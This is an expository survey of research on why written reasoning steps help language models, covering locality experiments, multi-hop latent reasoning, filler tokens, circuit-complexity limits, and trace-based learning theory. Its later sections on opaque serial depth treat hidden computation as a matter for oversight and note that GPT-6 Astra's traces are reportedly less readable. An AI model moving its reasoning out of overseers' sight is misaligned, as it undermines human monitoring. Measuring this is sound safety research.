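Prystawski and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on data from Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. They generated 100 nets, each with 100 yes/no variables and 100 random arrows. In each net, they held out 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly joined by an arrow. They then kept the ten nets in which these relations were strongest. This selection makes a gap easier to see, because when a pair is weakly related, the target's base rate is already nearly right.

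Each net supplied a million training samples. A local sample lists the values of a randomly chosen variable and the variables within a few arrows of it, in random order, with about a fifth of the variables left out. No sample contains both variables of a held-out pair. The first line of each sample names the target, which is the variable that comes last. A typical line reads "X42=1". The language model was a smaller version of GPT-2 with ten layers and about 33 million parameters, trained from random weights on 921.6 million tokens.

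The researchers then obtained probabilities for the held-out pairs in four ways:

- Direct prediction: the model gives the target's value right after the observed one.
- Scaffolded generation: the model first fills in the variables that lie between the two, which the researchers pick for it.
- Free generation: the model picks variables itself and continues until it writes the target's name.
- Irrelevant steps: the model fills in equally many variables that don't lie between the two.

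Results for the methods with steps are averages of ten samples. After local training, scaffolded and free generation were both significantly more accurate than direct prediction, a difference called the reasoning gap. Irrelevant steps did about as well as no steps, so longer text alone did not improve accuracy much. Free generation nearly matched scaffolded generation, which means the models could find useful steps without help. The pattern was the same in networks with 4.5 to 87 million parameters.

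Two further kinds of training data served as controls. "Fully observed" samples contained nearly all 100 variables, but never both members of a held-out pair. "Wrong locality" samples took their values from one net and their neighbourhoods from another, so variables appeared together in clusters but were mostly only loosely related, if at all.

| Training data | Direct error on pairs seen together | Traces that separate the pair | Benefit of steps on held-out pairs |
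|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.003 to 0.004 | 70% | Large |
| Fully observed | 0.013 | 69% | Little or none |
| Wrong locality | 0.052 to 0.056 | 34% | No reliable benefit |

The errors are mean squared errors on strongly related pairs that were not held out. With local data, the models predicted these pairs almost perfectly without intermediate steps, so they learned answers directly wherever the samples contained them. All the models had the same loss and the same amount of training, but whether they needed steps depended on which variables they had seen together. This counts against deriving the content reading from next-token prediction alone.

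A trace separates two variables if it includes enough of the variables between them to carry all the influence of one on the other. Such traces were twice as common after local training as after wrong-locality training. But separation only partly explains why reasoning helps. The fully observed models produced separating traces 69% of the time, probably because they listed so many variables, but gained little from them. The locally trained models failed to separate the pair in 30% of traces, yet their free generation was nearly as accurate as scaffolded generation.

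Models also needed less training with local data. In another run, Prystawski and colleagues showed a model all the variables together, including the pairs they had held out before. Direct prediction needed about 650 million tokens to match the accuracy that free generation reached after about 200 million tokens of local data. With more training, direct prediction could exceed that accuracy. Learning from full samples may be slow because each sample of 100 variables contains 4,950 pairs, most of them barely related.

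Some results support the argument less well. Chaining was less accurate than direct prediction with one or two sampled traces, and became more accurate only with more than three. This matters less for questions like the one about France, where the intermediate step has a single correct value and there is nothing to average over.

The theorem also wrongly predicts that a model will give an unseen pair the uniform probability, which is 0.5 for a yes/no variable. The trained models instead tended towards the target's base rate, which is 0.8 if C is 1 in 80% of all samples. The inequality still holds if base rates replace the uniform distribution, and it no longer needs the assumption about columns, but Prystawski and colleagues leave open why transformers behave this way. The tendency was clearest after wrong-locality training, where direct estimates had a mean squared distance of 0.02 to 0.03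 from the base rates. After local training the distance was about 0.115, so those models may have learned part of the distant relation without any reasoning steps.

The largest limitation is the setting, a world of 100 yes/no variables with no abstract concepts and no general rules that apply to new cases. The training samples also have the same form as the reasoning traces, since both name a target and then list variables until they reach it. A model trained on ordinary text, by contrast, has to learn from worked solutions or later training that a question can call for intermediate steps.

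Prystawski and colleagues consider their result most relevant to prompts without worked examples. For prompts that include them, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) theorize in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* that the examples show the model how to split a problem into smaller tasks it mastered in pretraining. The idea is similar, but the familiar pieces are whole tasks instead of pairs of variables.

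### Two facts from separate documents

Researchers can test the argument on real language models with "two-hop" questions, which require using one fact to look up another. Ordinary trivia makes a poor test. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it gets the answer without using the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point this out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, and they therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

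Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They made up 693 triples such as Russ, Hay and Showing, where Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. The two facts of a triple were always in separate documents. For 450 triples, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered with and without written steps. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243.

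The models recalled the single facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write the intermediate name, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss was about the same for the correct city as for a city taken from another question.

One possible cause was the order in which the layers store facts. If the layers that hold Hay's birthplace come before those that hold Russ's marriage, the network retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. Storage order alone would still leave about half the questions answerable. Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into Llama's lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and accuracy stayed at chance. They also added a training target that rewarded the network for representing the intermediate name partway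 through its layers. The network learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones.

Putting the two facts in the same training document raised accuracy on immediate answers above zero, as the locality argument predicts. But a document with both facts also lets a model link Russ to Showing directly, so the model may have answered without doing two lookups. Llama also got some immediate answers right without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts along with the facts from ten other triples.

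Another result is harder to reconcile with the argument. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on invented facts about fictional people, such as that someone's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that person's favourite language. No text had connected the fictional person with Scala's creator, yet Llama answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing anything first. When asked for the real facts directly, it got about 65% right, so its score was roughly a third of what it would have been had it always combined the facts correctly. A network can therefore combine facts from separate texts in a forward pass, though unreliably.

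Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises because the intermediate name has two roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to produce "Hay" as output, while training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to use "Hay" as input, and the two internal representations may not match. Writing the name down solves this, because the output token becomes an input token. They don't explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

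More training data can also teach models to combine facts. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two to four hops. The models learned to answer without writing out steps, but the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Training on easier questions first reduced the data requirement but did not remove it.

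### How far newer models have closed the gap

The models in those experiments were small or are now old. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested newer ones on questions that combined real facts in unlikely ways. For example, one question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models presumably knew both facts, but few texts would mention Tesla's age and the element together. Greenblatt also chose questions with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common one would score under 5%.

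| Model, answering immediately | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gives the network more positions to compute at but no new information. With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on immediate answers, got 99.7% of the single facts right and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason first. Gemini's figures are somewhat less certain because Greenblatt could not turn off its reasoning. He counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

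The models mostly have difficulty using one result to look up the next. When asked to add two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right and Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. When they had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, their scores fell to 36.0% and 7.3%. Retrieving facts from memory adds to the difficulty. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

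In September 2026, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, reported another large improvement. He wrote 24 prompts himself and ran each at least 20 times on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no reasoning tokens. Four of the prompts ask for an element whose atomic number is the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to Belgrade's airport, and each successive version describes Belgrade less directly:

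| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birth city, which is Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three. These are informal estimates from a small set of questions, and Astra may skip a step in some of them. Still, the last row shows that the length of the chain matters even when the extra link is easy. Adding Einstein's birthplace, a very well-known fact, cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%.

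The premise that a network cannot chain two familiar facts internally therefore no longer holds for the best of these models. It still holds for longer chains, but the length at which it starts to hold has risen from two hops to about five. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports an even larger jump on a test called n-hop lookup, from 63% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Astra, with no errors at up to ten hops. That success evidently doesn't carry over to every chain, since Astra scored 20% on the question that starts from Einstein.

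Astra's design may be part of the reason. According to a press report, it runs the text through some of its layers more than once before producing a token. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, cautions that the report may have misunderstood the technique, and notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do. Subramani suspects that the repetition gives the network several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. This would remove the ordering problem that Balesni and colleagues described, because a name found late in one pass could still be used to look up a fact in the next.

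## What a model can compute before it writes anything

Subramani's explanation of GPT-6 Astra's long chains depends on how many times a network can use one result to compute another before it outputs a token. In a standard transformer, the number of layers limits this number.

Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token position. It first uses an operation called attention to bring in information from earlier positions, then transforms each position's numbers separately. At any position, layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced there or at earlier positions, but nothing from layer 11. A network with 80 layers therefore performs 80 rounds of computation between reading a question and choosing the next token. A longer question increases the computation in each round, because each layer processes more positions in parallel, but the number of rounds stays the same.

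Writing a token gets around this limit. The network chooses the token after its last layer, and the next forward pass takes it in at the first layer, so all 80 layers can build on it. The next pass can also read internal results from earlier positions, but layer 10 gets only what layer 9 produced there, so only the token carries information from the last layer back to the first.

### One long answer or many short steps

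Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and someone gives a list of n instructions for rearranging them. The task is to say what order they end up in. With a pencil, one can write down the new order after every instruction:

- Start: ABCDE
- Swap the first two books: BACDE
- Move the last book to the front: EBACD
- Swap the first two books: BEACD

Each line depends only on the line before it and on one instruction. A list of 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 lines, and the last line is about as easy to write as the first.

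A network that must answer immediately can't write these lines. If it followed the same procedure internally, with one layer per instruction, an 80-layer network would run out of layers after 80 instructions. It could handle more by combining neighbouring instructions. For example, the first two together turn ABCDE into EBACD, so a single rearrangement can replace them. Combining 1,000 instructions in pairs leaves 500, then 250, and after ten rounds only one rearrangement remains. This method suits a transformer because it can combine all the pairs in a round at the same time. A list of n instructions takes about log₂ n rounds, which is far fewer than n but still grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

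Some tasks have a better shortcut. Suppose each instruction turns a seven-position dial by a given number of places. The order of the turns doesn't matter, so a network can add them up and take the remainder after dividing by 7. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the books, where the order of the instructions matters.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers from scratch on tasks of both kinds. Some models learned to write the partial result after every instruction. Others had to answer without writing anything, but in a "hint" condition they were also trained to predict the partial results, which they could not read back when computing the answer. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five items, only the models that wrote the partial results did well. The others mostly scored about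 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. On the dial task, shallow models with hints handled moderately long lists, although written steps still worked better.

The hints are an important control because written solutions also give a network more to learn from. On the rearrangement task, the extra information was not enough, and the models also had to be able to use their own earlier results as input.

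### The circuit class TC⁰

Complexity theorists describe limits of this kind with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which takes some 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, and it corresponds to the number of rounds.

A problem is in the class TC⁰ if constant-depth circuits can solve it for every input length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs. Enough processors working in parallel can therefore solve a TC⁰ problem in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. The class includes multiplying two long numbers, adding a long list of numbers and the dial task.

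The class NC¹ allows more rounds, since its depth can grow in proportion to log n, but its gates take at most two inputs. Combining instructions in pairs solves the bookshelf task within these limits. Barrington proved in 1986 that deciding whether five items end up back in their original order is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ circuits could decide it, the two classes would be equal. Most researchers expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists as open the even broader question of whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of n.

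In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it must answer immediately. They assume that the numbers inside the network have at most on the order of log n bits, where n is the input length. Their proof shows that a constant-depth circuit can carry out each layer's computation, so a fixed number of layers still gives constant depth. They attribute the limit to the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at a massive scale, and they expect other equally parallel networks to have similar limits. In *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024), Chiang extended the result to numbers far more precise than any practical system uses.

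Li and colleagues assumed instead that the number of bits stays constant as the input grows and that the network rounds after every addition. Such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰ because it lacks the MAJORITY gate. For long enough inputs, the transformer can't tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. This conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

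### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the limit changes with the number of tokens a transformer writes before it answers:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (on the order of log n) |
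| About n | All tasks that track one of a fixed number of states, including the bookshelf task, but none that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows follow from

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ T̃IME(t(n)² + n²)

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that transformers can solve with t(n) written tokens, and TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors don't count. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

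Merrill and Sabharwal prove the left side by building a transformer that imitates the machine, writing one token per machine step to record which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. The transformer uses these tokens in place of a tape. It adds up all past moves to get the machine's current position, then looks up the symbol the machine last wrote there. The right side contains a square because each new token can draw on all earlier ones, so a Turing machine that imitates the transformer has to reread the whole text for every token.

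The construction requires attention to divide its weight equally among the best-matching positions and to exclude the current position. It also requires a slightly more general form of the usual normalisation step. The upper limits hold with or without these idealised features.

A very short trace adds little to what a model can compute. Li and colleagues point out that if a trace consists of log₂ n tokens, each 0 or 1, only n different traces are possible. A shallow circuit can work through all of them at once and keep the one the network would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps.

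Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved similar results for arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, both with numbers modulo a prime so that each number is a single token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any fixed number of layers there is some problem size at which a transformer cannot give the answer directly, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. But a transformer with five layers and constant width can solve an arithmetic expression of any length by writing out the steps, carrying out one operation on each line and copying the rest.

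In their experiments, which also covered two standard problems about sequences, models that answered directly were mostly less than 60% accurate. Models trained on written solutions learned all four tasks and did well on inputs longer than those in training.

Li and colleagues gave the most general construction, showing that T written tokens are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. Each token gives the output of one gate, which later tokens use as an input. But the construction stores the circuit's wiring in the network's position encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position, and the theorem allows a different network for every input length. It therefore establishes how much computation fits into a trace, but not that one network could learn a method for all lengths.

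In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that even slightly longer traces make more problems solvable:

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)¹⁺ᵋ)

for any ε > 0 and any reasonable function r(n) that is at least n. For example, some problems are solvable with about n¹·⁰¹ written tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. The proof starts from the known fact that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time, so it doesn't need TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ. Going back and forth between transformers and Turing machines first gives a crude version, in which t⁹ tokens are better than t. Le and colleagues then narrow the gap by adding meaningless symbols to the input, which makes a given number of steps smaller relative to the input's length. The result covers only traces at least as long as the input, so it doesn't compare a short trace with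 none.

### What the theorems leave open

All of these results concern a fixed network whose input can grow without limit. When a theorem rules out a task, the network must start making mistakes at some input length, but that length could be far beyond any input people use. If combining two rearrangements took four layers, an 80-layer network could do 20 rounds of combining pairs, which in principle is enough for 2²⁰ instructions, or about a million. So the theorems don't put any particular short problem out of reach of a forward pass. For networks whose precision grows with the input, they also depend on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

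The theorems also concern what a model could do with some choice of weights, which training may not find. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, warns against inferring what a trained model has learned from a proof of capacity, or concluding from a model's failure that its design makes the task impossible. The paper also cites evidence that transformers can learn shallow shortcuts for tasks that seem to need sequential steps.

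In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models immediately answer arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. GPT-5.2 got 23.2% right and GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. The two scores may not be fully comparable, because OpenAI's interface didn't let the researchers start the model's reply for it, which could have affected which responses they counted. Even so, the result of Feng and colleagues applies to any standard transformer, so it can't explain such a large difference between the two models on these short problems.

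The theorems do support the computation reading for some long problems. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a standard transformer that tracks the books over a long enough list cannot reliably compute their final order before it begins the first line of working, so it has to compute the order through the steps it writes.

### How long a problem models can solve immediately

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and 18 co-authors measured what models can do without written reasoning. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and questions related to AI safety. Prompts and restrictions on the output format prevented the models from writing out their reasoning before they answered.

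To put such different questions on one scale, Ward and colleagues estimated how long each takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the question length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a three-minute horizon and b = 1 would correctly answer 75% of one-minute questions and 25% of nine-minute questions.

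GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled about every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. If the trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Earlier research on software tasks found that the horizon doubles every 182 days when models can reason in writing. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

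Their other measure of difficulty is the number of reasoning tokens a question needs, rather than the time it takes a human. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini tried each question eight times, and the shortest successful attempt set the token count. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, with a doubling time of 437 days (interval 341 to 571). This interval is narrower than the one based on human times, partly because the calculation includes uncertainty about the human times but none about the token counts. The measure excludes questions that o3-mini never solved, although the other models rarely solved them without reasoning.

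The human times are the weakest part of the method. Ward and colleagues had measurements for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The trend was roughly the same when they kept only questions with measured times, so the estimates probably don't explain the trend, though the exact figure of three minutes is less certain.

It is also unclear what kind of work the three minutes represent. Some questions test factual recall, where a person may need minutes to work out something a model has memorised. A person with a calculator can multiply two large numbers in seconds, but a network needs a lot of internal computation to do it. Some of the benchmarks call for long answers or several rounds of tool use, so a model could use earlier parts of its output to help with later ones. The horizon therefore measures performance without explicit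 reasoning on a mixture of tasks, which is broader than what a model can compute in one forward pass.

Ward and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, because a ban on reasoning is unusual for models trained to reason and may make them do worse than they could. The series also ends with GPT-5.5, so it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, which improved greatly on chains of lookups.

### Extra tokens that contain no reasoning

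Written steps give a network more forward passes and also carry results back to its first layer. Filler tokens, such as the count from 1 to 300 that helped Gemini 3 Pro chain facts, let researchers separate these effects. At each filler position, the network can use all its layers to compute something from the question, and the answer can draw on the results. But the filler is the same for every question, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer. It adds parallel computation without adding rounds, so the TC⁰ limit still applies.

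Older models did not benefit from filler. Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots didn't help LaMDA, and Pfau and colleagues (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with filler. They trained small transformers to use filler on tasks that split into parallel parts, but warned that larger language models might behave differently.

By December 2025, some models could benefit from filler tokens. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Greenblatt reported that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51% without any written reasoning. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. Repetition may also help because a second copy lets the network process the start of the problem with the end already available, which it can't do on the first reading.

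Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with ten worked examples in the prompt. These are some of their results for a count from 1 to 100:

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without → with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
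| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest apparent gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, but it has the same possible selection problem as GPT-5.5.

Filler changes more than the amount of computation. With Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that hurt most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. With the newer Qwen3.5-397B, filler lists of animals or colours reduced multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, and the model often abandoned the short answer format. In one test on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from accessing any earlier text, including the numbers to be multiplied. Multiplication accuracy still improved, so the benefit in that test must have come from something other than extra computation on the problem, such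 as a shift in the network's attention.

In other models, though, the filler positions hold intermediate results. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states can be inspected. One of its problems defines ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79. The answer, 164, requires the intermediate values 102, 81 and 243. On problems like this, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, filler raised its accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question didn't help on any of the paper's tasks.

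Brauer and colleagues then looked at which token each internal state would make most likely if the network produced its output directly from that state. In the problems that required recalling two facts, the first fact appeared at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

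To check whether the answer depends on these states, they copied the states at the filler positions from one system of equations into the model while it was working on another. The two problems had the same arithmetic but different intermediate values. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer only 6.4% of the time, so the filler states influence the result but don't determine it alone.

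The comparison with written reasoning fits the argument about layers. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 computed the intermediate values of an equation problem in order from lower to higher layers, all at the answer position. With filler, the values followed the same order through the layers but were spread over many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler thus gave the model more positions for the same computation, while written steps let it start each new step from a result it had already written.

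### Measuring the depth between tokens

TC⁰ describes how a limit behaves as inputs grow, but it doesn't give a number for a particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that does, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of operations a system can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as a written token.

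Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth using circuits rather than layers, because designs differ in what they call a layer. Each gate in a circuit does a simple operation on one or two numbers. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, for example, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function without being enormously larger than the network. Nobody can search through all such circuits, but the depth of any one of them is an upper bound on the network's depth.

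For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound is

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length would add only 20. The smallest model in the family, Gemma 3 1B, has a bound of 4,490. These figures don't mean that a model can take thousands of reasoning steps in its head. The circuit counts every multiplication and every level of addition along the chain, and a single lookup or sum in the sense of the earlier examples may use hundreds of them.

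Opaque serial depth depends on which tokens count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed rule under which a token breaks the chain of opaque computation if the network learned to produce it in pretraining on material that people can understand. Later training doesn't change which tokens qualify, even if it makes the traces unreadable in practice. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before they train a model, but the measure misses any loss of readability during training.

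For a standard transformer, the version of the proposal on Redwood Research's website gives the approximate formula

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where d is the number of values the network keeps for each token and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and T = 131,072, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. A reasoning trace of any length has the same opaque depth as one forward pass at that text length, because the count starts again at every token. If a model instead passed its internal states from one step to the next without turning them into text, the depth would be multiplied by the number of steps.

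No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. They found that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth for its number of layers because it contains long chains of operations that involve very little computation. The researchers consider this a flaw in their definition of depth.

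If the depth of closed models has grown just as slowly, more layers can't explain much of the yearly doubling that Ward and colleagues found. Most of it would have to come from networks storing more knowledge and using their existing layers better. Depth could increase quickly if models ran the text through the same layers several times, since a single repetition doubles the depth, which would otherwise take years. GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way. Readers can also learn much less about what it is doing from its reasoning traces than they could with earlier OpenAI models. The Redwood researchers think greater depth may be a significant part of the reason, although the cause is still unclear.

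## Whether steps are easier to learn than answers

A network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds. In one experiment described below, small networks had to write out a path through a simple graph. They learned to write it from the end back to the start, but did no better than guessing when they had to write it from start to end.

Training can fail because too many different rules fit the examples, or because finding a rule that fits them takes too much computation. Learning theorists separately measure how many examples and how much computation learning requires, and written steps can reduce both.

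### Learning from full traces or from final answers

Two papers from 2023, one by Malach and one by Wies and colleagues, gave early mathematical versions of this idea. According to Bachmann and Nagarajan's *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), both argue that next-token prediction can learn some otherwise unlearnable complex tasks if the training text contains the intermediate result of every step. Malach allowed a different rule at each position in the trace, so the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the trace's length. A language model uses the same weights for every token, and Joshi, Vardi and colleagues built this into a framework in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), which much of the later theory uses.

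In this framework, a fixed rule reads the text so far and outputs the next token, which is 0 or 1. Applying the rule T times produces a trace of T tokens, and the last token is the answer. The learner has a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. Its training examples contain either full traces or only questions and final answers. In both cases the learner is tested on predicting the final answers to new questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of including the steps in training.

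Suppose there are N candidates. Joshi and colleagues show that

(2/ε) × (log N + log(1/δ))

examples are enough, with or without traces. Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the acceptable probability of missing that target because of an unlucky sample. For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, about 670 final answers are enough, whether the traces have ten tokens or ten million. Applying each rule more often doesn't create more candidates, and a rule that gets over 5% of questions wrong is very unlikely to match 670 answers in a row.

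Training on traces takes fewer examples than training on final answers when the set of candidates is huge or infinite. For example, suppose a safe has a secret code of 1,000 binary digits, and each question asks for one of them, such as digit 613. A worked solution contains the whole code followed by the requested digit, so one solution is enough to learn every digit, while a final answer gives only one. Someone who has seen final answers for 400 of the digits has to guess the other 600, and will get about 30% of new questions wrong.

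Learning theorists often measure the complexity of a set of rules by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible combination of outputs. The rules that recite codes have a VC dimension of only 1 if each rule writes 0 whenever the text so far contradicts its code. So even when a set of next-step rules has a low VC dimension, it can take many final answers to learn one of them. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number needed can grow in proportion to T, but no faster.

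Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that this growth disappears when the learner sees full traces. For every set of rules with a finite VC dimension, there is a constant c such that, for every T,

m(ε, δ) ≤ (c/ε) × (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where m(ε, δ) is the number of traces needed to keep the error rate at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant depends on the candidate rules but not on the length of the traces. For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is about 120c for any T. With final answers alone, almost any rate of growth between none and proportional to T is possible, depending on the candidates. The length of a task by itself therefore doesn't determine how much the steps help.

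The constant in this proof can be enormous, because it may grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, brought the number of traces down to the order of

(v + log(1/δ))/ε

where v is the VC dimension. Learning a single step already takes this many examples in the worst case, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The bound holds even if the learner has to reproduce every token of the trace. But Li's method is impractical, since for each new question it considers all the traces that the candidates could generate.

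Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reach the same bound by training several predictors on random resamples of the traces and having them vote on each token. With δ = 0.05, 16 predictors are enough for traces of 1,000 tokens, and 26 are enough for traces of a million. Voting works because most of the predictors are right at any given step, even if different ones are wrong at different steps. A single predictor that fits all the training traces can have an error rate that grows with log T. Developers usually train one network, so some dependence on length may remain in practice, but log T only doubles when traces grow from a thousand tokens to a million.

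### The cost of finding the rule

Having enough examples is of little use if no computer can find a rule that fits them. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with linear threshold rules, which multiply each of the last d bits by a fixed weight, add up the results and a constant, and write 1 if the total is at least 0. In a full trace, each token gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy. Linear programming, a standard method, can solve all the inequalities together in a reasonable time.

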